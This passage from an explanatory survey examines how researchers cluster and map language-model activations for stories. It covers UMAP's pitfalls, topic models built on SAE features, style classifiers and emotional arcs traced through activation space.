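The first part is large when strongly linked points are far apart, and the second is large when unlinked points are close together. UMAP starts from a rough layout based on the network of links, then repeatedly pulls linked points together and pushes each point away from a few others picked at random.

### The settings

The number of neighbours (n_neighbors in the software) has the most influence on what the plot shows. Small values bring out fine detail and large ones bring out broad structure. When McInnes and colleagues applied UMAP to points scattered uniformly at random through a cube, small values produced clumps and strands that reflected only chance variation in where the points fell. This happens more with small samples, and they advise particular care below about 500 points, which would include a plot of two hundred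 stories with one activation each.

A UMAP plot with one point per sentence may also separate stories that share a theme. With 15 sentences in each story and 15 neighbours per point, most of a sentence's neighbours may come from its own story, and each story would then form its own cluster.

Another setting, min_dist, controls how close together points may be placed in the plot. McInnes and colleagues regard it as "essentially aesthetic". According to umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*, it works with the spread setting to determine how clumped the points look. A researcher can therefore make the same clusters look tight or loose without changing the data.

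The metric defines how distance is measured, and the default is ordinary straight-line distance. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* used cosine distance, which compares only the directions of activations, because features correspond to directions under the linear representation hypothesis. Cosine distance also ignores the size of activations, so a few very large ones cannot dominate. Centring changes cosine distances but not straight-line distances, so it affects which stories count as neighbours only under the cosine metric.

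Finally, UMAP uses random numbers to search for neighbours quickly and to choose which points to push apart, so its plots change from run to run. Fixing the random seed makes a plot repeatable, but its pattern might still vanish with another seed. Plots also depend on the software version. McInnes has added a warning that a future release will use a different layout procedure by default and produce different plots.

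In repeated runs in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, the outputs of attention steps separated from those of feed-forward steps every time. But some plots of Llama had a few extreme outliers that squeezed all the other points into a small area. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 points produced such outliers nearly every time, while fitting it to 100,000 often produced none. Points that are close together in a UMAP plot can also have very different activations. Two of the outliers landed almost on top of each other, although the cosine similarity between their activations was only about 0.08. One came from a full stop after "Russian Pancakes" and the other from a vertical bar in a different text.

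### t-SNE

The main alternative to UMAP is an older method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). It converts distances into probabilities that one point is another's neighbour, then looks for a layout with similar probabilities. Its main setting, perplexity, plays much the same role as UMAP's number of neighbours, and *Current best practices in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (2019) warns that changing it can greatly change how many clusters appear. The two methods are closely related. In *umap for tsne*, one of UMAP's co-authors traces its implementation back to t-SNE through a method called LargeVis, and *qSNE* (2020) attributes the differences between t-SNE and UMAP to settings and approximations. UMAP is usually faster because it doesn't normalise its weights over all the points. In tests by McInnes and colleagues, it took about six minutes to lay out 200,000 word vectors,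 compared with almost five hours for a standard t-SNE program. They also argue that UMAP keeps more of the large-scale structure, but neither method preserves long distances.

### What a UMAP plot does not show

**Size and density.** If the four distances in the worked example were ten times as large, ρ would be 10, σ would be about 4.1, and the weights would be the same. UMAP is designed to rescale distances around each point as if the data were spread evenly. The size of a cluster is therefore a poor measure of how varied its stories are. A hundred nearly identical generated tragedies could take up about as much area on the page as a hundred very different human ones.

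A gap between two groups in a UMAP plot means that UMAP found few strong links between them. The gap may reflect a real division, but it could also come from a low setting for the number of neighbours, a small sample, or a continuous range of stories with too few examples in the middle.

Once two unlinked points are well apart, moving them further apart barely changes UMAP's loss. With α = β = 1, an unlinked pair adds about 0.69 to the loss at a distance of 1, 0.010 at a distance of 10, and 0.0025 at a distance of 20. So if a plot places tragedies twice as far from comedies as from romances, the activations for tragedies may still be as similar to those for comedies as to those for romances. UMAP's axes, unlike PCA's components, also have no meaning of their own, so left and right cannot stand for sad and happy.

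### The dispute in biology

The most thorough argument about such plots comes from single-cell genomics, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. The data are much like activations, with one long list of numbers per cell, and biologists routinely use UMAP to look for cell types.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reducing the data to two dimensions. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets of neighbours are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. The averages were consistently above 0.7. At exactly 0.7, a cell would keep about 14 of its 30 neighbours. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings in the plots had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the original data. A two-dimensional PCA plot sometimes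 lost even more neighbours than UMAP or t-SNE.

Two of their other tests suggest specific problems for stories. In one, they merged two sets of cells using two different methods. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the original space, but in the UMAP plots the sets looked well mixed after one method and separate after the other. A plot of human and generated stories could similarly mislead readers about whether a model represents the two kinds of story differently. In the other test, they fitted UMAP to real cells and used the resulting layout to place evenly scattered random points, which took on a structure resembling that of the cells. New stories placed on a map fitted to earlier stories might likewise appear to fall into the earlier stories' genres.

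A year later, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defended the plots in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They conceded that UMAP and t-SNE do not preserve the original distances, but argued that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures of quality. They argued that better measures of whether neighbourhoods and classes are preserved show that the plots contain useful biological information.

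The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A plot that keeps 10 of a cell's 30 neighbours loses most of them, but a random layout of 10,000 cells would keep only about 0.09 on average. The plot can therefore still be far better than chance at putting similar cells in the same region. This can suggest that a group exists, but it isn't enough to measure the group. Chari and Pachter also found that predicting a cell's label from its neighbours worked consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. So there is little reason to test for a genre or theme using plot coordinates when the full activations are available.

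*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) calls UMAP and t-SNE central tools of modern biology, but still lists exaggerated differences between clusters, lost variation in density and trajectories that don't exist in the data among their known faults. The false trajectories are perhaps the most worrying of these for anyone plotting the course of a story. The paper presents software that shows where a plot distorts distances.

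### How one language-model study limited its claims

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used UMAP to follow a small language model through its training. They applied it to measurements called susceptibilities rather than to activations. The model had 16 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention steps. The researchers made small random changes to the model's weights and measured how each head's effect on the overall error varied together with the error on a particular token. This gave 16 susceptibilities for each of 260,000 tokens.

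The plot looked like a long, striped snake, with different kinds of token in different bands. It also had a fin, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. Spaces with more spaces before them tended to be further out on the fin, so the researchers concluded that the model had developed some way to tell such spaces apart and count them.

PCA would have missed the fin. The first two components accounted for 97.8% of the variance, but the fin was invisible even in a plot of the first three, where its tokens sat in the middle of a dense group of points. A plot can therefore miss interesting structure even when its components explain most of the variance. UMAP was useful here for finding something to investigate.

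Wang and colleagues knew of the faults that Chari and Pachter had described, and confined their analysis to large-scale patterns that depend on which points are near each other. They varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that didn't appear in every plot. Changing min_dist made no substantial difference. They also trained three more models from different starting weights and found a fin in each. Most usefully, they showed from the original 16 numbers, without using UMAP, that the average susceptibilities changed as the number of preceding spaces grew.

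Some of their observations are less certain. In the main model, the fin separated from the body of the snake during training and later rejoined it. The gap persisted when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125, but only one of the other three models showed a similar separation. The researchers advise caution about the snake's overall shape because UMAP can distort long distances. They also don't know how the model counts spaces. The model they studied had only two layers and three million parameters.

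In a follow-up study of a larger model, Pythia-14M, most of the same group stopped relying on the plot altogether. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, call their UMAP plot "purely illustrative" and look for clusters in the original space. They link each of 780,000 tokens to its nearest neighbours there, then search for groups with low conductance:

conductance = total weight of links leaving the group / total weight of links at its members

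A group whose members link mostly to one another has a conductance near 0. The search found 510 clusters that the researchers could interpret, such as words that start sentences, or brackets that follow the name of a function. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and half of them matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a related model. They represent kinds of token, which are far simpler than themes or plots, and they still depend on how the researchers scaled the data and defined neighbours. But the same procedure would work on story activations, and a cluster of tragedies found this way could not be an artefact of reducing the activations to two dimensions.

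## Themes and literary style as clusters

A program can sort stories into groups without labels, but a researcher still has to work out what the stories in each group have in common. This method suits fiction, where readers often disagree about labels. However, stories can end up in the same group because they share an author, a period or a set of character names.

### From vectors to named themes

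Topic models are programs that find recurring subjects in a collection of texts. BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst introduced in 2022, does this by clustering. Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, ran it on conversations with chatbots. The steps would be the same for stories:

1. A small language model turns each story into a single vector, called an embedding.
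2. UMAP reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions.
3. A clustering program, HDBSCAN, finds regions where the points are dense.
4. A formula picks out the words typical of each cluster.
5. A person or a language model reads those words and names the cluster.

HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters itself and leaves stray points unassigned. Bhandarkar and colleagues excluded these points from their main analysis. In fiction, they could well be the stories with the most unusual themes. The main alternative, k-means, puts every story in a cluster, but the researcher must choose the number of clusters, *k*. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each story to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its stories, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Clustering UMAP's coordinates with either method can turn a false gap in the layout into a boundary between themes.

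To find typical words, BERTopic treats each cluster as one long document. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, give the formula, which for words is

weight = (count in this cluster) × log(1 + *A* / (count in all clusters))

where *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose *A* is 10,000. If "said" occurs 100 times in a cluster and 2,000 times overall, its weight is 100 × log(6), or about 179. If "depot" occurs 40 times in the cluster and only 50 times overall, its weight is 40 × log(201), or about 212. "Depot" therefore ranks higher, although it is less than half as common in the cluster.

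The embeddings in this pipeline are different from the activations that interpretability researchers study. Bhandarkar and colleagues used MiniLM, which is designed to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. If BERTopic groups tragedies together, that is evidence about MiniLM and the texts, but only weak evidence about how a generative model such as Llama represents tragedy. The two are easy to confuse because some researchers also call a generative model's activations "embeddings".

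### Can activations identify an author's style?

In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut novels into excerpts of roughly 10 to 100 tokens, ignoring sentence boundaries. They ran each excerpt through Llama-3.2-1B, a small generative base model with 16 layers, and recorded the activation at the last token after every layer.

Their first test compared George Eliot's *Silas Marner* with Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, trained a linear classifier on 70% of the excerpts and tested it on the rest. The classifier did poorly on very short excerpts and in early layers, where the last token's activation contains little information about the preceding text. With longer excerpts and deeper layers, accuracy rose above 90%. Three other models with 1 to 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and so did the larger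 Qwen3-14B on a novel by Melville and one by Austen.

The classifier reached its best accuracy with only about 16 of the largest principal components. The difference between the two novels is therefore among the main sources of variation in these activations, and PCA would not discard it.

For a harder test, Sarfati and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise 13 novels by seven authors from excerpts of 128 tokens. It was right 75% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Its mistakes are more interesting, because it confused novels by the same author far more often than novels by different authors:

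| Author | Novels | Confusion within the author's work | Confusion with other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne | *The Scarlet Letter* (1850), *The House of the Seven Gables* (1851) | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | *The Voyage Out* (1915), *Night and Day* (1919) | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Austen | *Sense and Sensibility* (1811), *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), *Emma* (1815) | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | *Roughing It* (1872), *Life on the Mississippi* (1883) | 13.3% | 2.3% |
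| Melville | *Moby Dick* (1851), *Pierre* (1852) | 6.6% | 2.1% |

Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations encode style. Subject matter probably plays a part too, because the network rarely confused two novels that Melville published a year apart, one about whaling and the other about a family in New York State.

Vocabulary could explain much of the result. When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each excerpt, a linear classifier still told Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy. They concluded in the preprint that the main signal might be vocabulary rather than syntax. They report no text-only baseline, so counting words might work just as well.

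Names are another possible cue, since the excerpts still contain them. An experiment with translations doesn't rule this out. A classifier trained to tell Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French scored 79% in French and 82% on the English translations, so it can't have depended on French vocabulary. But it could still have relied on the characters, places and subject matter, which survive translation, arguably better than the prose style does.

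To control for subject matter, Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics, such as guilt, sailing and marriage. Linear classifiers could still separate the two models' writing, which is good evidence that separation doesn't require differences in topic. However, the classifiers may have relied on each model's favourite words or names, and the result doesn't show what separated the real novels.

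Period is a less likely explanation for the pattern of mistakes. Each author's novels were published within about a decade of each other, so they share the language of their time. But the four novels by Hawthorne and Melville all appeared in America between 1850 and 1852, and the network seldom attributed Hawthorne's writing to anyone else.

A more basic problem is that the classifiers were trained and tested on excerpts from the same books, so they could learn to recognise a book without learning anything about its author. *Looking for the inner music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) avoided this by keeping one novel per author out of training. It fine-tuned language models to name the author of sentences of 20 to 50 words, drawn from 81 novels by 27 authors, so its results concern the models' answers and not frozen activations. On the unseen novels, the two best models named the right author for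 roughly one sentence in four, about 6.5 times as often as guessing would. Overall, they also beat two methods based on word counts. Masking proper nouns lowered accuracy on the unseen novels by about 9% for Llama-3 8B and 4% for Flan-T5 XL. This suggests that some of an author's style carries over from one book to another, and that names account for only part of the models' accuracy.

Hicke and Mimno also found that shuffling the words pushed Flan-T5 XL below one of the word-count methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 97% that Sarfati and colleagues obtained, because Flan-T5 XL had learned the task from normal sentences, whereas Sarfati and colleagues fitted their classifiers to shuffled text. A model that has learned to use word order can depend on it heavily, even if vocabulary is enough to tell two novels apart.

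Some models may simply recognise famous books. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 8B could name the author of 33% of the sentences, and of 88% of those by Dickens. Sarfati and colleagues checked whether their models could continue passages from the novels and found no substantial memorisation. A model might still recognise a novel it can't reproduce, although this is less likely for a model as small as Llama-3.2-1B.

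Sarfati and colleagues also present a UMAP "map of style" in which novels by the same author overlap. They made the map from the 32 numbers computed by the next-to-last layer of the network they had trained to tell the novels apart, rather than directly from Llama's activations. That training encouraged separate clusters.

Embedding models may be less sensitive to style. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared texts by three authors with language models' imitations and found that the embeddings were only weakly to moderately sensitive to each author's style.

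### Stories show what essays state

The bus story never uses the word "loyalty", as an essay on the subject probably would, so a reader has to infer the theme from a driver who restarts her engine for one old man. This is a serious problem for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the classic topic model. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and it finds the topics from words that tend to occur in the same documents. It could find a topic about buses and depots in the bus story, but probably not the theme of loyalty.

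In *Tell, Don't Show*, Lucy, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) offer a simple remedy called Retell. They give a language model a passage of up to 250 words and ask it to describe, summarise or paraphrase the passage in one paragraph for a literary scholar. They then remove character names, very common words and very rare words from the retellings, and run LDA on what remains. A retelling of the bus story might mention devotion, loss and retirement, words that LDA can use.

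The evaluation used 11,600 passages that Goodreads readers or the study guides SparkNotes and LitCharts had tagged with themes, and sorted the tags into 27 topics. For each set of passages with the same tag, crowdworkers rated how closely the set's most prominent predicted topic matched the tag. For passages that SparkNotes had tagged with gender, LDA on the original text gave the topic "n't, got, say, man, know", while LDA on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries gave "societal, women, expectations, norms, men".

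| Method | Share of topics rated "very related" to the tag |
|---|---|
| LDA on the original passages | 3% to 27%, depending on the number of topics |
| Asking a language model for topic labels | 28% to 48%, depending on the model |
| LDA on paraphrases | 50% on average |
| LDA on summaries | 59% on average |
| LDA on descriptions | 60% on average |

Summaries and descriptions worked better than paraphrases, as expected if abstraction helps. Paraphrases by Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, were an exception and worked well, but they also fit this explanation because they read like summaries. GPT-4o mini's paraphrases stayed close to the original detail and worked less well.

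The easiest themes were war, religion and education, and the hardest were hypocrisy, ambition and innocence. Retell and direct labelling were closer on individual passages. Two experienced annotators rated the top topics for 50 passages from 1 to 3. With GPT-4o mini, Retell's first topic scored up to 2.81, compared with 2.59 for direct labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, direct labels scored higher, at 2.64 to Retell's 2.40. In a preliminary test with the stronger GPT-4o, the two approaches did about equally well on themes, so Retell is mainly useful with small models.

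Lucy and colleagues also tried the method on books taught in American high schools, looking for passages about race and cultural identity. Some retellings left out important content, such as a racist stereotype in the passage. Others added details from elsewhere in the book, such as a character's Iranian background. These additions matter for research on activations because a model may produce the right theme from summaries it has seen of a famous novel, without working the theme out from the passage.

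Retell is relevant here even though it doesn't examine activations. A model that can state the theme of an unfamiliar passage must compute something about that theme at some point. But it might do so only when asked for a description, so the theme may not be present in the activations while the model is reading the story.

### Topic models built on SAE features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few entries, called features, in a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of content. Several groups have built topic models that use SAE features in place of words. In principle, a feature for devotion could be active in the bus story even though the word "devotion" never appears.

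Zheng and colleagues applied an existing SAE with about 16,000 features to layer 10 activations from the generative model Gemma 2 9B. For each document, they counted the tokens at which each feature's activation exceeded the 80th percentile of its usual non-zero values. They used a language model to filter out features with little bearing on topics, such as those for grammar, then ran versions of LDA, BERTopic and a third topic model on the remaining counts.

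The researchers tested the resulting topics on eight collections, including poems and short stories from an online writing forum. GPT-4.1 repeatedly read a document and chose the better of two models' topic sets for it. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The SAE versions beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. On the three hardest collections, which were short or abstract texts, their average lead was 195 points, which corresponds to winning about 75% of the time.

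Part of that lead may come from the descriptions. An SAE topic comes with phrases describing its features, while a word-based topic is a list of words, so a judge may prefer whichever reads better. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test after turning both kinds of topic into one-sentence summaries. They also ran an intruder test, in which GPT-4.1 had to spot the one item out of six that came from a different topic. The results for LDA were:

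| | Stories, words | Stories, SAE features | Poems, words | Poems, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo with original descriptions | 1545 | 1813 | 1573 | 1662 |
| Elo with summaries | 1439 | 1674 | 1522 | 1536 |
| Intruder test accuracy | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

After the change to summaries, the lead nearly disappeared for poems but mostly remained for stories, although the story topics were no more coherent than before. When 68 people judged the poems with summaries, word-based BERTopic came first, though its lead over one of the SAE models wasn't significant. The SAE features do seem to group creative writing differently than word-based models do. On Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the SAE topics matched a word-based topic fairly well, but on poems and stories most did not.

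Zheng and colleagues also turned their topics into steering vectors. Weak steering with a topic about sports statistics left Gemma writing about other things, but stronger steering produced text about basketball. But sport is much more concrete than a literary theme, and steering alone doesn't show that Gemma uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

Other SAE topic models start from embeddings, so their results concern the texts and not a generative model's computation. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, explain why SAEs suit this task. Suppose that a document's embedding *x* is a sum of topic directions *w*, each multiplied by a strength *a* that is zero or positive, plus some noise. Under certain assumptions, the most probable strengths are those that minimise

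‖*x* − (*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …)‖² + *c*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

where *c* is a constant. The first part is the error in rebuilding the embedding, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. This is also what a standard SAE minimises in training. One of the assumptions is that topics contribute independently, which may be a poor fit for fiction, where jealousy seldom appears without love.

Their model with 50 topics scored 54% on an intruder test across five collections of reviews, news and tweets, compared with 45% for the next best model. They left out BERTopic because it gives each document at most one topic. They also warn that embeddings contain information about sentiment, length and style, which an SAE may pick up along with themes.

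In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) compared topics with known categories using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a category's documents a method finds with the share of its choices that are correct. On newsgroup posts, LDA scored 0.37 with words and 0.68 with SAE features. The best other method using the same embeddings scored 0.55, so the SAE added something beyond the embeddings. On Reuters news stories, plain word counts were slightly ahead, at 0.34 to 0.32. None of these collections is fiction, and a theme like "innocence" is far harder to identify than a subject like "oil" or "baseball".

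### Naming a cluster

The simplest way to name a cluster is to read its most typical stories. These can be misleading, since the stories nearest the centre may all be about funerals while the rest are about other kinds of loss. Labels for SAE features have the same problem, and can be wrong even when they sound convincing. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) use labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the texts that activated each feature most strongly. They regard these labels as preliminary, and their software lets users test a feature on new text.

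Joh and Yu use a stricter procedure. They give one language model ten texts that activate a feature strongly, ten that activate it moderately and ten that don't activate it, and the model writes a short label. A second model, given only the label, predicts which of 60 texts activate the feature. Joh and Yu keep the label if the F1 score is at least 0.8. A researcher could test the name of a story cluster similarly by asking someone who knows only the name to pick out the cluster's members from a mixed set.

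The features that pass this test are not always the most useful ones for sorting documents. In one comparison on the newsgroup posts, letting each document activate 32 features instead of 8 raised the F1 score for categories from 0.56 to 0.66 but reduced the share of features with reliable labels from 35% to 14%. Using only the reliably labelled features generally made the sorting worse. A researcher who looks only at clusters with clear names may miss much of the information that separates the stories.

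Joh and Yu also used different methods to name the same topics. For one set of political posts, the method based on typical words produced "Gun rights", while the method based on SAE features produced "American culture wars", which covered more of the discussion. For a set of news stories about oil, giving a language model sample documents to read gave "Ecuador oil crisis", which was too narrow, while the SAE features gave "OPEC oil market".

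A newer approach translates the vector itself into words. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) trains a decoder to describe a text's style from its style embedding. The training texts were written by a language model asked to use specific combinations of 1,010 style features, so the decoder's descriptions can be checked against the features requested. The paper argues that when a language model describes style from the text alone, its descriptions are prone to bias and invention.

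Similar methods exist for a generative model's activations. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about their own activations. In 2026 it introduced Natural Language Autoencoders, a method also meant to turn Claude's internal activity into text.

Finding literary themes would be a demanding use of these tools. If a translator describes the activation at the end of the bus story as "loyalty at the end of a working life", the theme might be present in the activation, or the translator might have detected only a bus driver and a last shift and added the theme that usually goes with them. One test would be to change a sentence so that Ruth drives off and leaves the old man at the stop, then see whether the translation changes with the theme or stays the same because most of the vocabulary does.

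## Emotional arcs as paths through activation space

A clustering program treats a whole story as one point, but a story's mood changes as it goes on. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut popularized this idea in a lecture where he drew stories as curves on a blackboard. Time ran from left to right, and the main character's fortune ran from bad at the bottom to good at the top. He called one curve "man in hole", because the character gets into trouble and then gets out. The bus story has roughly that shape, though Ruth gets only partly out of trouble.

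### Arcs from word lists and embeddings

Researchers have long computed such curves from word lists. A program averages the positive or negative scores of the words in a window of text, then moves the window through the book to produce a sentiment arc. The method needs long windows because a few words can easily skew the average in a short one. The last sentence of the bus story is the warmest, but the program might score it mainly on the word "dark". In the first sentence, it could count "missed" as negative even though Ruth never missed a shift.

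Embeddings can follow other qualities besides sentiment. Literary scholars cut 2,965 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, into passages of 128 tokens and computed an embedding for each passage. They then built seven "semantic axes", for gender, class, morality, collectivity, nature, emotion and order. The morality axis, for example, is

axis = mean(embeddings of contexts with "good", "virtue", …) − mean(embeddings of contexts with "evil", "wicked", …)

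and a passage's score is its cosine similarity to the axis. On 420 test sentences, the sign of the score matched the intended side 80% of the time on average. The scholars stretched or compressed each book's scores to 300 points, smoothed them and averaged the books.

The average curves were far from flat. The morality curve had a range of 2.54, compared with 0.013 when the scholars shuffled the passages within each book, so the order of the passages matters. But most of the curves made their largest move in the first fifth of the book, where prefaces and scene-setting tend to be, so this part of the curve may have little to do with plot. Several curves followed sentiment closely; the collectivity curves, for example, had a median correlation of 0.85 with sentiment arcs for the same books. The embeddings also came from MiniLM, which is not a generative model.

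### Following a story sentence by sentence

Bigelow and colleagues looked for arcs in the activations of a generative model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took their texts from SimpleStories, a collection of short machine-written stories. The training set had 2,500 stories, with 500 in each of five styles (adventure, classic, lighthearted, melancholy and tragic), and the test set had another 500.

The tracked concepts fell into three groups of six. The first group contained the emotions happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. The second contained genres. The third was an arbitrary mixture, including animals and magic, used for comparison because its members have no obvious relation to one another.

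After each sentence, the researchers showed Llama the story so far and asked how strongly a concept applied to it, from 0 to 10. They did not simply take the number that Llama was most likely to print. They weighted every possible answer *i* by its probability *p*(*i*) and divided by 10:

rating = (1/10) Σ *i* × *p*(*i*)

If Llama gave 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the rating would be 0.71.

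In the main example, a boy called Samuel finds an old lantern, falls down a hole, and discovers frightened creatures trapped in a cave. He clears the entrance and they thank him. The plot is almost literally "man in hole", and the ratings fit that arc. Happiness drops when Samuel falls, sadness rises when he finds the creatures, and both reverse at the end.

The researchers also ran each story through Llama without asking it anything, and recorded the activation at the last token of every sentence. They trained linear probes to predict the ratings from these activations, then corrected the predictions for systematic bias. At layer 9 of 32, the root-mean-square error on the test stories was 0.09 for emotions, 0.09 for genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts, each about one point on the original 0-to-10 scale.

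Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a plain-language account of the work from the interpretability company that published it, gives this accuracy as a reason to trust the ratings. The probes do show that the activations contain information about Llama's later answers before it has seen the question. How much information is harder to tell, because the error needs comparing with how much the ratings vary:

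share of variance explained = 1 − (error / standard deviation)²

A probe with an error of 0.09 would explain 91% of the variance in ratings if their standard deviation were 0.3, but only 19% if it were 0.1. Disgust is presumably rare in simple stories, so its ratings may vary little, and a probe could get a small error by always predicting a low number.

Bigelow and colleagues also report no text-only baseline. Words such as "cried" and "cheered" might predict the ratings nearly as well as the activations do. The arbitrary concepts were nearly as easy to decode as the emotions, so linear probes can apparently predict Llama's answers to many kinds of question about a simple story. This makes them a practical way to follow a story, but their accuracy is not evidence that the model organises emotions in a special way.

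Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, studied 636 single sentences, not stories, each scored by hand for state of mind, from despair and self-blame up to compassion and peace. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations explained 78% of the variance in the scores. Zhao also ran a word-frequency baseline and reports that word statistics alone could not account for the pattern. Removing one direction from the recorded activations cut the explained variance to 27%, while removing a direction learned from shuffled scores made almost no difference. Much of the information about the scores therefore lay along a single direction. Zhao edited only the recorded activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen uses that direction.

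### Two maps of the same emotions

Bigelow and colleagues wanted to know whether related concepts are close together in activation space. For each concept, they selected the 1,000 highest-rated sentences, with no more than three from any story. They fitted PCA and UMAP to these sentences, once using the ratings and once using the activations, which gave two maps. They could then place every sentence of a story on each map and draw the story's path.

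Samuel's path begins in a positive region, moves into a negative one and comes back. In both the emotion and genre maps, positive concepts lie at one end and negative ones at the other, with surprise and adventure in between.

The smoothness of these paths is weak evidence. Llama rated the whole story so far, so one new sentence would usually change the ratings only a little, and gradual change alone can produce arcs after dimensionality reduction. The activation map also reflects how far the story has progressed, since a PCA plot coloured by sentence number showed a clear pattern. Part of any path may therefore reflect only that progress. The turns in Samuel's path are stronger evidence because they match the changes in his luck.

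To compare the maps, the researchers averaged the positions of each concept's examples and measured the distance between every pair of concepts. They also compared the emotions with data from 1977, in which people rated emotion words for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is).

| Distances compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and activations, emotions | .92 |
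| Ratings and activations, genres | .89 |
| Ratings and activations, arbitrary concepts | .71 |
| Ratings and human valence and arousal, emotions | .93 |

These correlations are high, but each is based on only the 15 distances between six concepts. The distances are not independent, since moving happiness on the map changes five of them at once. Bigelow and colleagues report *p* < .001 for all four correlations. A fairer test would reassign the six names on one map in every possible way and count how often the correlation was at least as high. There are only 720 ways to do this, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/720, or about .0014. Even if the 15 distances were independent, a correlation of .71 would give a *p*-value of about .003, so the researchers probably counted each distance more than once.

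A single division among the emotions could also account for most of the agreement. On both maps, happiness and surprise form one group and the other four emotions form another, so eight of the 15 pairs span the two groups. If those pairs were 3 units apart on average and the rest were 1 unit apart, with each distance varying randomly and independently on each map (standard deviation 0.3), the expected correlation would be about .92, even though the maps agreed only on the division. The real agreement probably goes further, because the researchers found the same hierarchy of smaller groups on both maps.

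Valence alone could also produce a high correlation in the human data, because happiness is pleasant, surprise is often neutral or pleasant, and the other four emotions are unpleasant. The list is a weak test of arousal, because only sadness is usually a calm emotion.

Using extreme examples causes another problem, because Llama's ratings determined which sentences represented each concept on both maps. If many of the saddest sentences were also among the most fearful, both maps would place sadness and fear closer together, however the activations were organised. It is also unclear where ordinary sentences belong on maps fitted to extremes. UMAP will still place a mildly sad sentence on a map made from very happy, very sad and very angry ones, but its layouts can impose structure on new points, as Chari and Pachter showed with random data.

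The arbitrary concepts give some idea of how much agreement to expect without a meaningful domain. Their correlation of .71 is not surprising, because concepts can occur together in the stories, as animals and magic do when the animals talk. The correlation for emotions was higher, at .92, but with 15 distances in each comparison, a standard test for the difference gives a *p*-value of about .09, even if we generously assume that the distances are independent. We can reasonably conclude that the ratings and activations group emotions and genres in broadly similar ways, but the evidence that they agree much more on these than on a random collection of concepts is suggestive at most.

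The ratings are also limited because they describe the story as a whole. In the cave, the creatures are frightened, Samuel is busy moving rocks, and a reader may already expect a happy ending, but Llama gives one rating for fear. Vonnegut's curves follow one character's fortune, so studying those curves in activations would require separate ratings for Samuel and the creatures. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts don't make this distinction.

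### Valence and arousal with more emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues used 171 emotions, which makes for a much better test of the overall geometry. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, later repeated that part of their work and describes the design in detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics:

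171 × 100 × 12 = 205,200 stories

The stories for each emotion covered the same topics, so differences in subject matter cannot easily explain differences between the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They also found the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues and removed these from the vectors.

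In a PCA of the 171 vectors, the first component accounted for about 27% of the variance and had a correlation of .81 with human ratings of valence. The second accounted for about 14% and had a correlation of .66 with human ratings of arousal. Human ratings were available for 45 of the emotions.

Hollowell had Claude write a new set of stories to the same design and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a base model from a different developer. The first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, close to Claude's figures. The first correlated with valence at .72 and the second with arousal at .67. Hollowell considers the valence result replicated, but not the arousal result. When PCA used only the 45 emotions with human ratings, arousal no longer matched the second component. The correlation between arousal and that component also changed sign several times in the first 27 of Gemma's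 46 layers.

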